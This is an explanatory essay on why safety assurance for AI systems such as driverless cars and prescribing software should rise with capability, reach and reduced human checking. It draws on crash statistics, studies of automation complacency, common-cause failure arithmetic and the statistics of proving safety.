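# Why assurance requirements should rise with AI capability instead of falling once parity is reached

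## What human parity and assurance mean

Safety assurance means using evidence and argument to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When a machine takes over a human job, such as driving a car or reading a medical scan, it is natural to compare it with the person it replaces. Many safety rules therefore accept an automated system at human parity, meaning that it performs as well as a stated human reference, such as a competent and careful driver. People disagree about what to require of systems that pass parity and keep improving.

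Driverless taxis have made it a practical question whether an AI system that matches human performance should have to prove more than before, or less. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a study of these cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared them with human drivers. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). David Harkey, the institute's president, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and added that the current system for collecting crash data is too weak to monitor a large expansion.

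### Capability, autonomy, reliance and reach

Arguments about that question depend on four properties of a system. Capability is what the system can do in tests, and how well. Autonomy is how much it does without a human approving or correcting each step. Reliance is how much people act on its output without checking it. Reach is the number of decisions, people or places it affects. The four often increase together, so it is easy to treat them as one.

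The capability of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, is separate from its autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a choice the developer makes. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unwatched in the background. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned the same idea into a review procedure at ExxonMobil. Reviewers score what an agent can do on a five-level scale, then decide separately how much it may do, using the capability score only as an upper limit. One data engineering agent scored high but got a lower permitted level because of the risk, how easily people could undo its actions, and how ready the organisation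 was. Companies treat staff the same way when they require a signature for work an employee may be able to do alone.

People can rely on a system more than its capability warrants. Systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise need an alert driver ready to take over at any moment, yet IIHS warns that many drivers trust them too much. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure AI agents, also lists over-reliance as a risk even at Level 1 on a scale of autonomy.

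Reach is the easiest of the four to separate from the others. If Waymo put five times as many cars on the road with the same software, the software would be no more capable, but any fault in it would be in five times as many cars. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that with everyday AI "minor risks may become intolerable when replicated on a vast scale".

The four are still linked. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) points out that a system can gain autonomy only if people direct and oversee it less often or less strongly. An owner is much more likely to allow that once the system has stopped making obvious mistakes. So capability makes it possible, and probably tempting, to grant the other three, though no one has to.

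### What could rise or fall after parity

An assurance requirement is what a developer must show, and how rigorously, before and during use. Developers commonly show it in a safety case, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes as documented evidence together with a structured chain of arguments. A call for requirements to "rise" could mean a higher safety level, more rigorous evidence or closer supervision during use.

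The acceptance criterion sets how safe a system must be before anyone may use it. In automated driving, such criteria define where risk becomes unreasonable, according to *Risk Management Core* (2023). Parity is one candidate for that threshold, and *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) reports that the UN and EU driving rules take human performance as their baseline. A regulator could require more, such as half the human crash rate, and the public may want much more than that. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat a judgement that death by autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than death in an accident that a human driver starts.

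Rigour concerns how sure everyone has to be that the system meets the criterion, whatever the criterion is. Bloomfield and Rushby say a full assurance case should include a judgement of how safe the system is and another of how much confidence the first deserves. Confidence of 95% means expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. A regulator could therefore keep the criterion at parity and still require more rigour, by asking for 99% confidence or for reviewers independent of the developer. Waymo makes a related distinction on its safety page, where it describes crash statistics as "retrospective validation" and says it uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

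Supervision during use includes both the operator who watches a system work and the regulator who watches a whole fleet. Greater autonomy by definition means less supervision by the operator, so more is left to the regulator, who currently sees little. US companies must report self-driving car crashes but not the miles driven, and without mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that the other companies do not. The institute wants the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to require disclosure, and Waymo supports stronger reporting rules, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

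People who disagree about "requirements" often have different ones in mind. On the day IIHS published its results, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, complained that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless. "Progress, not perfection, must be the standard", he said in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). Adkins was rejecting a higher safety level, but GHSA asked in the same statement that officials have the tools to monitor performance and respond to problems. Harkey sounded more cautious, but he wanted better data and did not ask for a lower crash rate. As far as these statements go, both could support the same rule. A real dispute is more likely to remain over rigour before deployment, because that requirement takes time.

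### The two positions

The parity view holds that a machine needs no further assurance once it matches a competent human. Human drivers kill more than 36,000 people a year on American roads. If a machine crashes less, then on this view delaying it for further proof is like withholding a treatment that works, because passengers and pedestrians are injured in crashes it would have avoided. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin analysed Waymo's data on nearly 100 million driverless miles and found 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) presented this result as a compelling case for a public health breakthrough.

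On the rising-requirements view, parity is one point on a scale, with no special effect on risk. As a system keeps improving, people give it more freedom, trust it more and use it in more places. The human checks that used to catch its errors disappear, and the remaining errors affect more people at once. It therefore becomes more important that the maker's safety claim is true, even as the chance of any single error shrinks.

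Versions of this second view already exist in the literature. Zheng and colleagues argue that as autonomy grows, people find it harder to undo a system's actions and contain its failures, so the two highest levels on their scale need "significantly stronger justification and safeguards". Hodge and colleagues argue for more assurance because more autonomous systems work in less predictable surroundings and will more often meet situations that nobody planned for. Both arguments start from autonomy, so neither shows that greater capability alone calls for more assurance.

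The positions also conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different moments. The parity view is strongest on whether to switch from the human to the machine today, while the rising-requirements view is mostly about what should happen as the machine's role grows afterwards. Someone could consistently hold that Waymo should keep driving now and that it should provide more evidence before it runs five times as many cars.

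### Which human, and at which task

"Human level" has no single meaning. Waymo compares its cars with "an average human driver" on a similar mix of streets, and that average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA objected to this standard in the headline of *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). An alert, competent driver is a higher standard, and an expert is higher still. The standard also depends on whether the human has help. A driver whose car brakes automatically in an emergency, or a radiologist with software that flags suspicious spots, may do better than the same person unaided. If the aided human is the realistic alternative to the machine, that is the fair comparison. The same machine can be above, at or below parity depending on the reference, so a claim of parity that names no reference means very little.

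The other problem is that parity usually describes an average. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that may pass school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025 and said the fix had reached every affected car by mid-November. Most of the incidents NHTSA is examining happened after that.

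This is consistent with the crash figures. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, and encounters with school buses are a small share of all driving, so the failure barely affects the crash rate. A fleet can crash far less often than the average human driver and still be worse than an ordinary careful driver at a task where a mistake could kill a child. The driving rules offer little help with this problem. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* finds it unclear how regulators could deal in practice with anything beyond net accident statistics.

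Adkins could reply that officials should judge the technology on millions of miles of data and not on an isolated incident or a viral video. That seems right about isolated incidents. The school bus problem is harder to dismiss, because it is a repeated failure at one identifiable task and it continued after the repair. Claims Journal also carried reports in October that Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 vehicles, which would spread any remaining fault of this kind much more widely without changing the average.

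### From consequence to capability

Engineers of critical systems have long required more rigorous evidence where failure would have worse consequences, and this rule does not depend on human performance. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it by contrasting a home fridge with a safety-critical system. As criticality (roughly, how much harm a failure can do) rises, evaluators need more confidence in the safety claim, and the people who check the work need more independence from the people who did it. Developers also need more than extra effort to meet the requirements for highly critical systems. Aviation works with failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour, and reaching them takes different methods of development and justification from those used for everyday software.

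The rule applies to a system in a particular setting. The US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The same code could be subject to light requirements in a seat-back screen and strict ones in an autopilot.

The claim that assurance should rise with capability adds to this rule the premise that more capable systems tend to end up with more autonomy, reliance and reach, and that these determine how bad a failure can be. If that premise holds, rigour should rise with capability for the same reason that an autopilot needs more of it than a fridge. But greater capability does not by itself make failures more harmful, and a chess program that gets stronger endangers nobody new. If an owner improves a system but keeps the human sign-off, the same users and the same tasks, the older rule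 gives no reason to ask for more evidence, and might well support asking for less.

A separate argument for the claim is that evidence of safety can become harder to trust as systems grow more capable. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) describe how rising automation moves decisions from people to the system and lets it operate in more open surroundings, where designers cannot fully specify safe behaviour in advance. They call doubt about whether a safety argument is complete and valid "assurance uncertainty", and they expect it to grow with system complexity in automated driving. Bloomfield and Rushby have a similar worry about machine learning. Nobody can yet follow in detail how a large learned model works, so evaluators rely on random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures), which provide very low confidence. A system could therefore become safer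 while the case for its safety became harder to trust, and its maker would have to do more work to offer the same confidence as before.

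## How a more accurate system can do more harm

A system can make fewer mistakes per decision and still harm more people in total, if it makes many more decisions and people check fewer of them. The arithmetic is short:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × s

The harm from uncaught errors is Np(1 − c)s, where N is the number of decisions the system makes (its reach), p is its error rate, c is the share of its errors that a human catches in time, and s is the harm from one uncaught error. Capability directly affects only p. Greater autonomy and reliance both tend to lower c, because they remove checks or make them cursory, and s depends on the job people give the system. When p shrinks, harm still rises if N(1 − c)s grows by a larger factor than p shrinks.

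### An invented example

Suppose a hospital group uses software to approve prescriptions, and each wrong approval that no pharmacist catches harms one patient, so s = 1. Version one handles 10,000 prescriptions a year and gets 4% of them wrong. Pharmacists check nearly all of them and catch 90% of the 400 errors, so 40 patients are harmed. Version two gets only 1% wrong, so the hospitals give it 200,000 prescriptions a year. The pharmacists, who now rarely see an error, catch only 40% of the 2,000 it makes, and 1,200 patients are harmed.

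The software now does 30 times as much harm because N rose 20-fold and the uncaught share of errors rose sixfold, from 10% to 60%, while p fell only fourfold (20 × 6 ÷ 4 = 30). The share of prescriptions that harm a patient also rose, from 0.4% to 0.6%.

But humans approved the other 190,000 prescriptions before version two took them over. If they made uncaught errors in 2% of those, they harmed 3,800 patients a year, and version one's 40 bring the old total to 3,840. Version two cuts that to 1,200. If a hospital group refused the upgrade because version two would injure thirty times as many people as version one, 2,640 more patients would be harmed each year. The parity view is right here, and a rise in the harm a system causes is not by itself a reason to hold it back.

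Being wrong about p, however, does more harm with version two. Suppose the developer's tests were too easy and the true error rate is one percentage point higher than everyone believes. That mistake harms 10 extra patients with version one and 1,200 with version two.

| | Version one | Version two |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year (N) | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Error rate (p) | 4% | 1% |
| Share of errors humans catch (c) | 90% | 40% |
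| Patients harmed | 40 | 1,200 |
| Extra patients harmed if p is one point higher | 10 | 1,200 |

### What better evidence is worth

The sensitivity of harm to the error rate is N(1 − c)s, which is 1,000 for version one and 120,000 for version two. A fault that adds a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate therefore harms one more patient a year in version one and 120 more in version two. An audit that would catch this fault in either version would prevent 120 times as much harm in version two, the more accurate one.

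The case for rising requirements is strongest here because it doesn't depend on the system being worse than the people it replaced. Even with a true error rate of 2%, version two would harm 2,400 patients, well below 3,840. Nobody would have reason to regret the switch, but 1,200 people would have been harmed by a fault that more careful testing might have found.

Deciding whether to switch is easy to confuse with deciding how hard to look for remaining faults. To switch, the hospitals need to know only that version two's error rate is below 3.2%, the rate at which it would harm as many patients as the old arrangement. If the developer's estimate is 1%, the margin is comfortable enough that fairly modest evidence might be enough. How hard to look for remaining faults depends on how many people each fault would reach, so a system that is clearly worth switching to can still justify a much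 larger search for faults than its predecessor did.

An audit protects patients only if it leads the developer to fix a fault, the hospitals to restrict the software to safer uses, or the pharmacists to go back to checking. But if the group holds version two back for a month of extra testing, about 220 patients come to harm who would otherwise have been fine. Counting a year of benefit, the delay prevents more harm than it causes only if the testing cuts the error rate by more than about 0.18 percentage points. This is a reason to test the system during limited use and increase N gradually, rather than wait a long time at the start.

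Better supervision can partly substitute for accuracy. Raising the catch rate from 40% to 70% would halve version two's harm, just as halving its error rate would. So a regulator who cannot get better evidence about p could ask for a better check on the output, provided the check works.

The formula treats p and c as independent, although a developer who fixes the obvious errors first will be left with ones that are harder to notice, so c could fall even if the checkers worked as hard as ever. It also ignores the harm people do when they overrule a correct output, which matters in studies comparing AI alone with a human and AI together. And because s is an average, it may hide a few disasters. But whether requirements should rise depends mostly on whether N rises and c falls as p improves in real deployments, as in the example.

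### More decisions

Owners plainly give good systems more to do. It is less clear how much of that is new activity and how much is work that people did before, and the difference affects the comparison with humans. If at least 58,000 of version two's additional prescriptions replace human approvals, total harm falls. If fewer do, it rises, since an approval that no human would have made has no human errors to set against it. (It may have benefits, which the formula doesn't count.)

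For cars, the estimates of new activity are modest. Nordqvist (2026), in *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*, reports a review that combined 195 estimates from 26 published articles. On average, they predicted that automated vehicles would increase total driving by 5.95%. The expected benefits included more independence for people who cannot drive. The 5.95% figure is an average of researchers' estimates, not a measurement of today's robotaxis. If it is right, the extra driving would offset only a small part of the 68% reduction in crashes that the insurance institute found for Waymo.

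N in the formula counts only the decisions of one system. Total driving in a city could grow by 6% while one company's software went from doing a thousandth of that driving to half of it. A fault in the software would then affect more than five hundred times as many journeys.

### Fewer errors caught

The idea that automation weakens the people who supervise it is much older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits where designers automated normal operation and left a human operator to watch for trouble and take over. Bainbridge argued that only someone actively running the process could do this job well.

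An operator needs more skill than usual in an emergency, but may have lost it through years of only monitoring. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. Knowledge fades too, because people quickly recall only what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

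Human attention is also limited. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can stay focused for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when they fail. Managers tried to keep operators attentive by having them write a log, but found that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

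One of these points applies especially to systems above human parity. If the owner installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator can't reliably judge which of its decisions to reject. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The paper also contains an early version of the view that requirements should rise with capability. The most successful automated systems rarely need anyone to intervene, so their operators get the least practice and may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Where failures develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they should not build the process.

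*Ironies of Automation* argues from industrial experience and doesn't quantify the effects. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured something close to c. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simple PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than those with changing reliability.

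This is good evidence for complacency, but it supports the formula's worry less directly than people often assume. The difference that mattered was between steady and changing reliability. The experimenters did not find simply that better automation made people less watchful, and automation that was steadily poor lulled them too. A system that has improved until it almost never fails will seem steady to its users, so the result probably carries over, though that is an inference. The participants also detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. Complacency appeared when they had other things to do, which is the normal situation for a pilot or a pharmacist, and is usually why somebody bought the automation. (The sessions lasted half an hour, so they say little about Bainbridge's operator on a long night shift.)

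Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, looked for a pattern across 18 experiments. They ranked the automation in each by degree, which rises when the machine does more of one stage of a task or takes on a later stage, such as choosing an action after analysing information. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and recovered less well when the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues found these losses most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing the action. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

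### Contrary results

Not everyone accepts that the lumberjack effect holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the predicted trade-offs. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested the claim. Their objection has some merit, because if adding automation made little difference to the operators' work, its failure would probably make little difference either. But if the experiment was not a proper test, the effect has still not been demonstrated in complex work settings, where it would matter most.

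In a response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody can deduce how people will perform in them from experiments on simpler tasks. This is a reasonable objection to taking a value of c from a meta-analysis, and it applies equally to a developer's assumption that human checkers will keep catching 90% of the errors.

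In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues report more encouraging results from simulated rail signalling. Participants reported less workload as automation increased, during both normal running and disruption, and their performance varied least at the highest level of automation. This suggests that automation can leave a person with more capacity to deal with trouble. But the experiment doesn't settle what happens when the automation itself is wrong, because a faulty signalling system calls for a different kind of attention than a disrupted timetable.

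The evidence on driving is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis of cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises, notes that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, while others had conflicting results on whether workload changed. Individual crashes show how a good record can erode attention, but not how often this happens. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* describes how Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's supervised driving system for years, bent down to pick up a phone, wrongly believing that the system was on. The car veered into oncoming traffic.

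The same article mentions a 72-year-old Tesla owner who has trouble seeing at night and credits the car with avoiding a pedestrian. The system may well have made that driver safer. But a person who relies on it because of poor night vision will also struggle to catch its mistakes at night, so c is lowest for the users who gain most from the system. Guy Mangiamele, whose firm evaluates new car technology, told reporters that such a system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before making a mistake. A driver can stop expecting mistakes over that distance, but that rate is still far too high for a car with no effective supervisor.

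*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides the clearest recent evidence from medicine that using AI may erode doctors' skill. It covers four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out possible growths in the bowel, and compares 795 examinations done before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it afterwards. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a large fall for a period of a few months. The study was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. It also measured how doctors perform without the AI, rather than how often they notice its errors, but a doctor who has become worse at finding growths is probably also worse at spotting one that the AI has missed.

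On this evidence, c is likely to fall when a system is steadily reliable and its supervisor is busy with something else, but the size of the fall is very uncertain, especially for trained professionals. A developer whose safety case depends on human checks should therefore measure the catch rate with the actual users and measure it again as the system improves, because a value from the first month of version one is poor evidence about version two.

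### Drivers around automated cars

Other drivers, as well as the operator, can compensate for a car's mistake. They brake, swerve, and leave gaps that give everyone time to react. When engineers assess hazards in road vehicles, they rate controllability, which is how easily the people involved can avoid harm. If other drivers come to expect that automated cars will always give way, they may leave less room to react.

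*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares the gaps human drivers leave when they cut in front of a Waymo and in front of another human driver. The data came from 25,906 driving scenarios recorded by Waymo's cars, each about nine seconds long, and included 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of a human driver. Gaps were shorter than ten metres in 68% of the cut-ins on the Waymo and about 52% of the others. Drivers also cut in on the Waymo at higher speeds, but the gap was still smaller among cut-ins at similar speeds, at 7.51 metres against 9.25.

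They offer two explanations. Some drivers may deliberately exploit a car they know will give way, and others may have learned that it brakes smoothly and judged, perhaps correctly, that less room is enough. An earlier field test supports the idea that people change their behaviour. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* tested 18 drivers in a controlled environment in the Netherlands with a "Wizard of Oz" vehicle, a car that appears automated but has a human in control. According to Alhuraish and colleagues' summary, participants accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely, which the experimenters attributed to the automated car's defensive driving.

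It is much less clear that the smaller gaps are dangerous. The most extreme cut-ins, with gaps under five metres, were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%). In 91.4% of the cut-ins on the Waymo, the other car was going at least as fast as the Waymo when it crossed the line, so the gap was not yet closing. The difference between the two groups is also statistically small, since their distributions overlap heavily.

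Crash records also suggest that, for now, Waymo's cars make up for whatever margin other drivers take away by cutting in closely. If close cut-ins were causing many collisions, one would expect Waymo's cars to rear-end the vehicles that cut in. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often. The closer cut-ins still matter for assurance, because a developer who tests against recordings of humans driving among humans will test on wider gaps than the car meets in service. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend planning for an extra buffer of at least two metres for this reason.

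### When every copy has the same fault

An expected value does not show how harm clusters. If each of 1,000 delivery robots has a probability of 0.001 of failing on any given day, the fleet averages one failure a day, whether or not the failures are independent.

If the robots fail independently, the daily number of failures stays close to that average. On about 37% of days no robot fails, and on another 37% exactly one does. The chance of ten or more failures on the same day is about one in ten million, so the company could expect such a day about once every 25,000 years.

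Now suppose that each robot's only risk of failure comes from a fault in their shared software, which stops all of them when triggered. On one day in 1,000, or about once every three years, all 1,000 robots fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. On the other days none fail. The average is still one failure a day, so a rule that compares average failure rates with a human reference would treat the two fleets alike.

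A common fault can account for most of the risk of a large failure even if it causes only a small share of each robot's failures. If a tenth of each robot's failure probability comes from the common fault, the whole fleet has a one in ten thousand chance of stopping on any given day, or about once in 27 years. A day with ten or more failures is then nearly a thousand times as likely as it would be if the robots failed independently.

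Each failure can also do more harm when many happen at once. A company that expects one stranded robot a day might employ two people to rescue them, but those two could reach only a few of a thousand robots stranded on the same day. The catch rate c then collapses, and s may rise too if the robots block roads that ambulances need. Many human drivers can also do badly at once, in fog or on a holiday weekend, but a million drivers do not all develop the same new defect overnight.

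A shared fault causes simultaneous failures only when something triggers it in many systems at once. Waymo's cars shared a school bus fault, but each car had to meet a school bus before it could fail, so the violations came one at a time. A lost network connection or a faulty update could affect every car at once. Shared software also lets the company send one repair to every car, which nobody can do for human drivers, although Waymo's school bus repair apparently did not work.

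Common causes also weaken the evidence that a large fleet seems to provide. Suppose the 1,000 robots run for 100 days without a failure, which looks like 100,000 separate successes. If failures were independent and occurred at the assumed rate of one per thousand robot-days, the company would have expected about 100 of them. But if all the risk comes from a shared fault that strikes one day in a thousand, the chance of a clean record is about 90%, because the fleet has in effect run the same trial 100 times. In addition to more miles or hours of operation, an assurance requirement that rises with reach would therefore have to cover what the copies have in common, what could trigger a shared fault, and whether the operator can keep part of the fleet on an older version until a new one has proved reliable.

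### The doomed climber

*AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) starts from the same claim that later failures of stronger systems are worse, but draws the opposite conclusion about safety work, arguing that safety measures may themselves be dangerous.

Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. If she falls now she breaks a few bones, and if she falls later she dies, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk. Their argument about AI has the same structure. It assumes we are sure that a safety failure will occur, meaning something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the result to be, and safety measures raise the expected level of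 power at that first failure. Since we should not do what we expect to make things worse, it follows that we should not provide the safety measures.

Cappelen and colleagues don't extend this to all safety work. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time. Maintenance checklists may have helped bring about larger aircraft, but Cappelen and colleagues think the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh the occasional crash. They present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects its conclusion to say which premise is false.

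Cappelen and colleagues argue, against optimists who deny that failure is certain, that merely making disasters rarer doesn't help, because it postpones the next one until AI is more powerful. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt that it can, because safety measures always depend on fallible people and institutions, and because preventing harm requires precision that causing it does not. They think using AI to improve safety would not solve the problem, since even a brief period in which the capacity for harm outpaced safety could be disastrous.

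If the chance of catastrophic failure is 1% this year and halves every year, the yearly chances add up to only 2%, and the system has about a 98% chance of never failing, however long it runs. If human fallibility keeps the yearly chance from falling below 0.1%, failure becomes practically certain in the long run, though it might take a thousand years. The claim that failure is certain therefore depends on the risk having a minimum above zero, which Cappelen and colleagues make plausible but do not establish. A weaker form of their worry about growing danger holds without that minimum, because expected harm stays the same if the possible damage doubles every year while the chance of failure halves. They acknowledge that damage may have a limit, in which case this argument stops applying once a failure would already do the maximum damage.

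Another reply is to accept that failure will come and try to soften it, as a net would soften the climber's fall. Cappelen and colleagues think that undoing harm is even harder than preventing it, and that mitigation can delay failures until they are worse. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock face could be a great idea, since the climber could grab them on the way down. This matters because many ordinary assurance measures work like handles, including limits on what a system may do alone, the ability to shut it down, and staged release.

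The remaining objections concern the focus on the first failure. One is that people learn from failures, and another is that AI may do enough good along the way to justify the risk. A third is that even if disaster is coming regardless, we should still prevent the smaller ones before it. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who will destroy a town and a city whatever anyone does. Saving a village from the terrorist makes the first attack larger, but it is obviously still right. They answer that nobody can be so sure that an AI disaster is coming, and that safety measures might bring the final disaster forward by attracting investment. They call the hope for net benefits a gamble. That seems fair for a technology that might kill everyone, but much less fair for prescriptions, where version two raises the software's own harm from 40 to 1,200 and still spares 2,640 patients.

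Learning from failure is a better reply than Cappelen and colleagues allow, because failures can be informative without being catastrophic. The school bus violations in Austin are an example. An assurance regime that collects such cases can learn some of what a serious accident would teach, without the same harm. This works only where small failures resemble large ones, which may not be true of the AI systems that Cappelen and colleagues have in mind.

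The premise most relevant to assurance requirements is that safety measures let the climber go higher. Chalk does this, but a requirement can also limit how high she goes. If she must show at each ledge that she can hold on before climbing further, and stays there when she can't, the requirement doesn't raise the expected height of her first fall. A hospital group could apply the same condition to each increase in N and each reduction in checking.

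Assurance that stops at parity can increase exposure to the faults it missed. Suppose a regulator approves the first version of a prescribing system based on 10,000 prescriptions that pharmacists checked attentively, and requires no further assurance. The approval gives hospitals the confidence to hand over 200,000 prescriptions and relax their checks, although nobody has tested the system under those conditions. Any fault the regulator missed can then affect more patients, and pharmacists are less likely to catch it.

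## How much evidence a safer-than-human claim needs

A hospital group that wants to know whether its prescribing software has a rare fault can count how many prescriptions the software handles without an error. A longer clean record is better evidence, and it is easy to work out how much better if the trials are independent and the failure rate p stays constant. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were so high that this chance fell below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so the highest plausible value of p satisfies

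(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n failure-free trials, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. For example, 300 prescriptions without an error are still compatible with an error rate of 1%. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

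### Miles needed to rule out road deaths

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

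A target ten times stricter needs ten times the distance, so the same fleet would have to drive 2.75 billion miles, which would take 125 years. These are minimum distances because they assume nobody dies. A single death during the test would raise the distance needed for the original target from 275 million to about 435 million miles, even if the car was as safe as its developer hoped.

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so developers can test claims about them with far less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated these distances, all for 95% confidence:

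| What the developer must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car's rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

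Waymo's record can therefore be strong evidence about crashes but weak evidence about deaths. The nearly 100 million driverless miles that Slotkin analysed are enough to detect a large difference in crashes. But even if nobody had died over that distance, we could conclude only that the death rate was below about 3 per 100 million miles, which is almost three times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

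Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. Fleets are now much larger than the 100 cars Kalra and Paddock assumed. If Waymo ran 20,000 cars for ten hours a day at 25 miles per hour, the cars would cover 275 million miles in 55 days, but by then the public would already be riding in them.

### Better cars need fewer miles to beat humans

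The safer a car really is, the less driving it takes to show that it beats human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the comparison is

n = λ × (2.49 ÷ (H − λ))²

where H is the human death rate and λ is the car's true rate. The constant 2.49 corresponds to 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the car passes the test if it is as good as assumed. The required distance shrinks quickly as the gap between H and λ widens. A car 5% safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles, and a car 20% safer would need 11 billion.

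The formula is an approximation that works poorly when few deaths occur, so an exact calculation is better for larger advantages. A car 80% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 580 million miles to show that it is safer. Human drivers would cause about six deaths on average over that distance, and two or fewer only 5% of the time. The car would have an 87% chance of causing two or fewer.

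This result favours the parity view. If the acceptance criterion stays at parity, a car 80% safer than humans can meet it with about a twentieth of the driving that a car 20% safer needs. Regulators could reduce the distance further with a non-inferiority test, which requires showing only that the car is not worse than humans by more than a small margin. With a 10% margin, the formula gives about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion for the car that is 20% safer.

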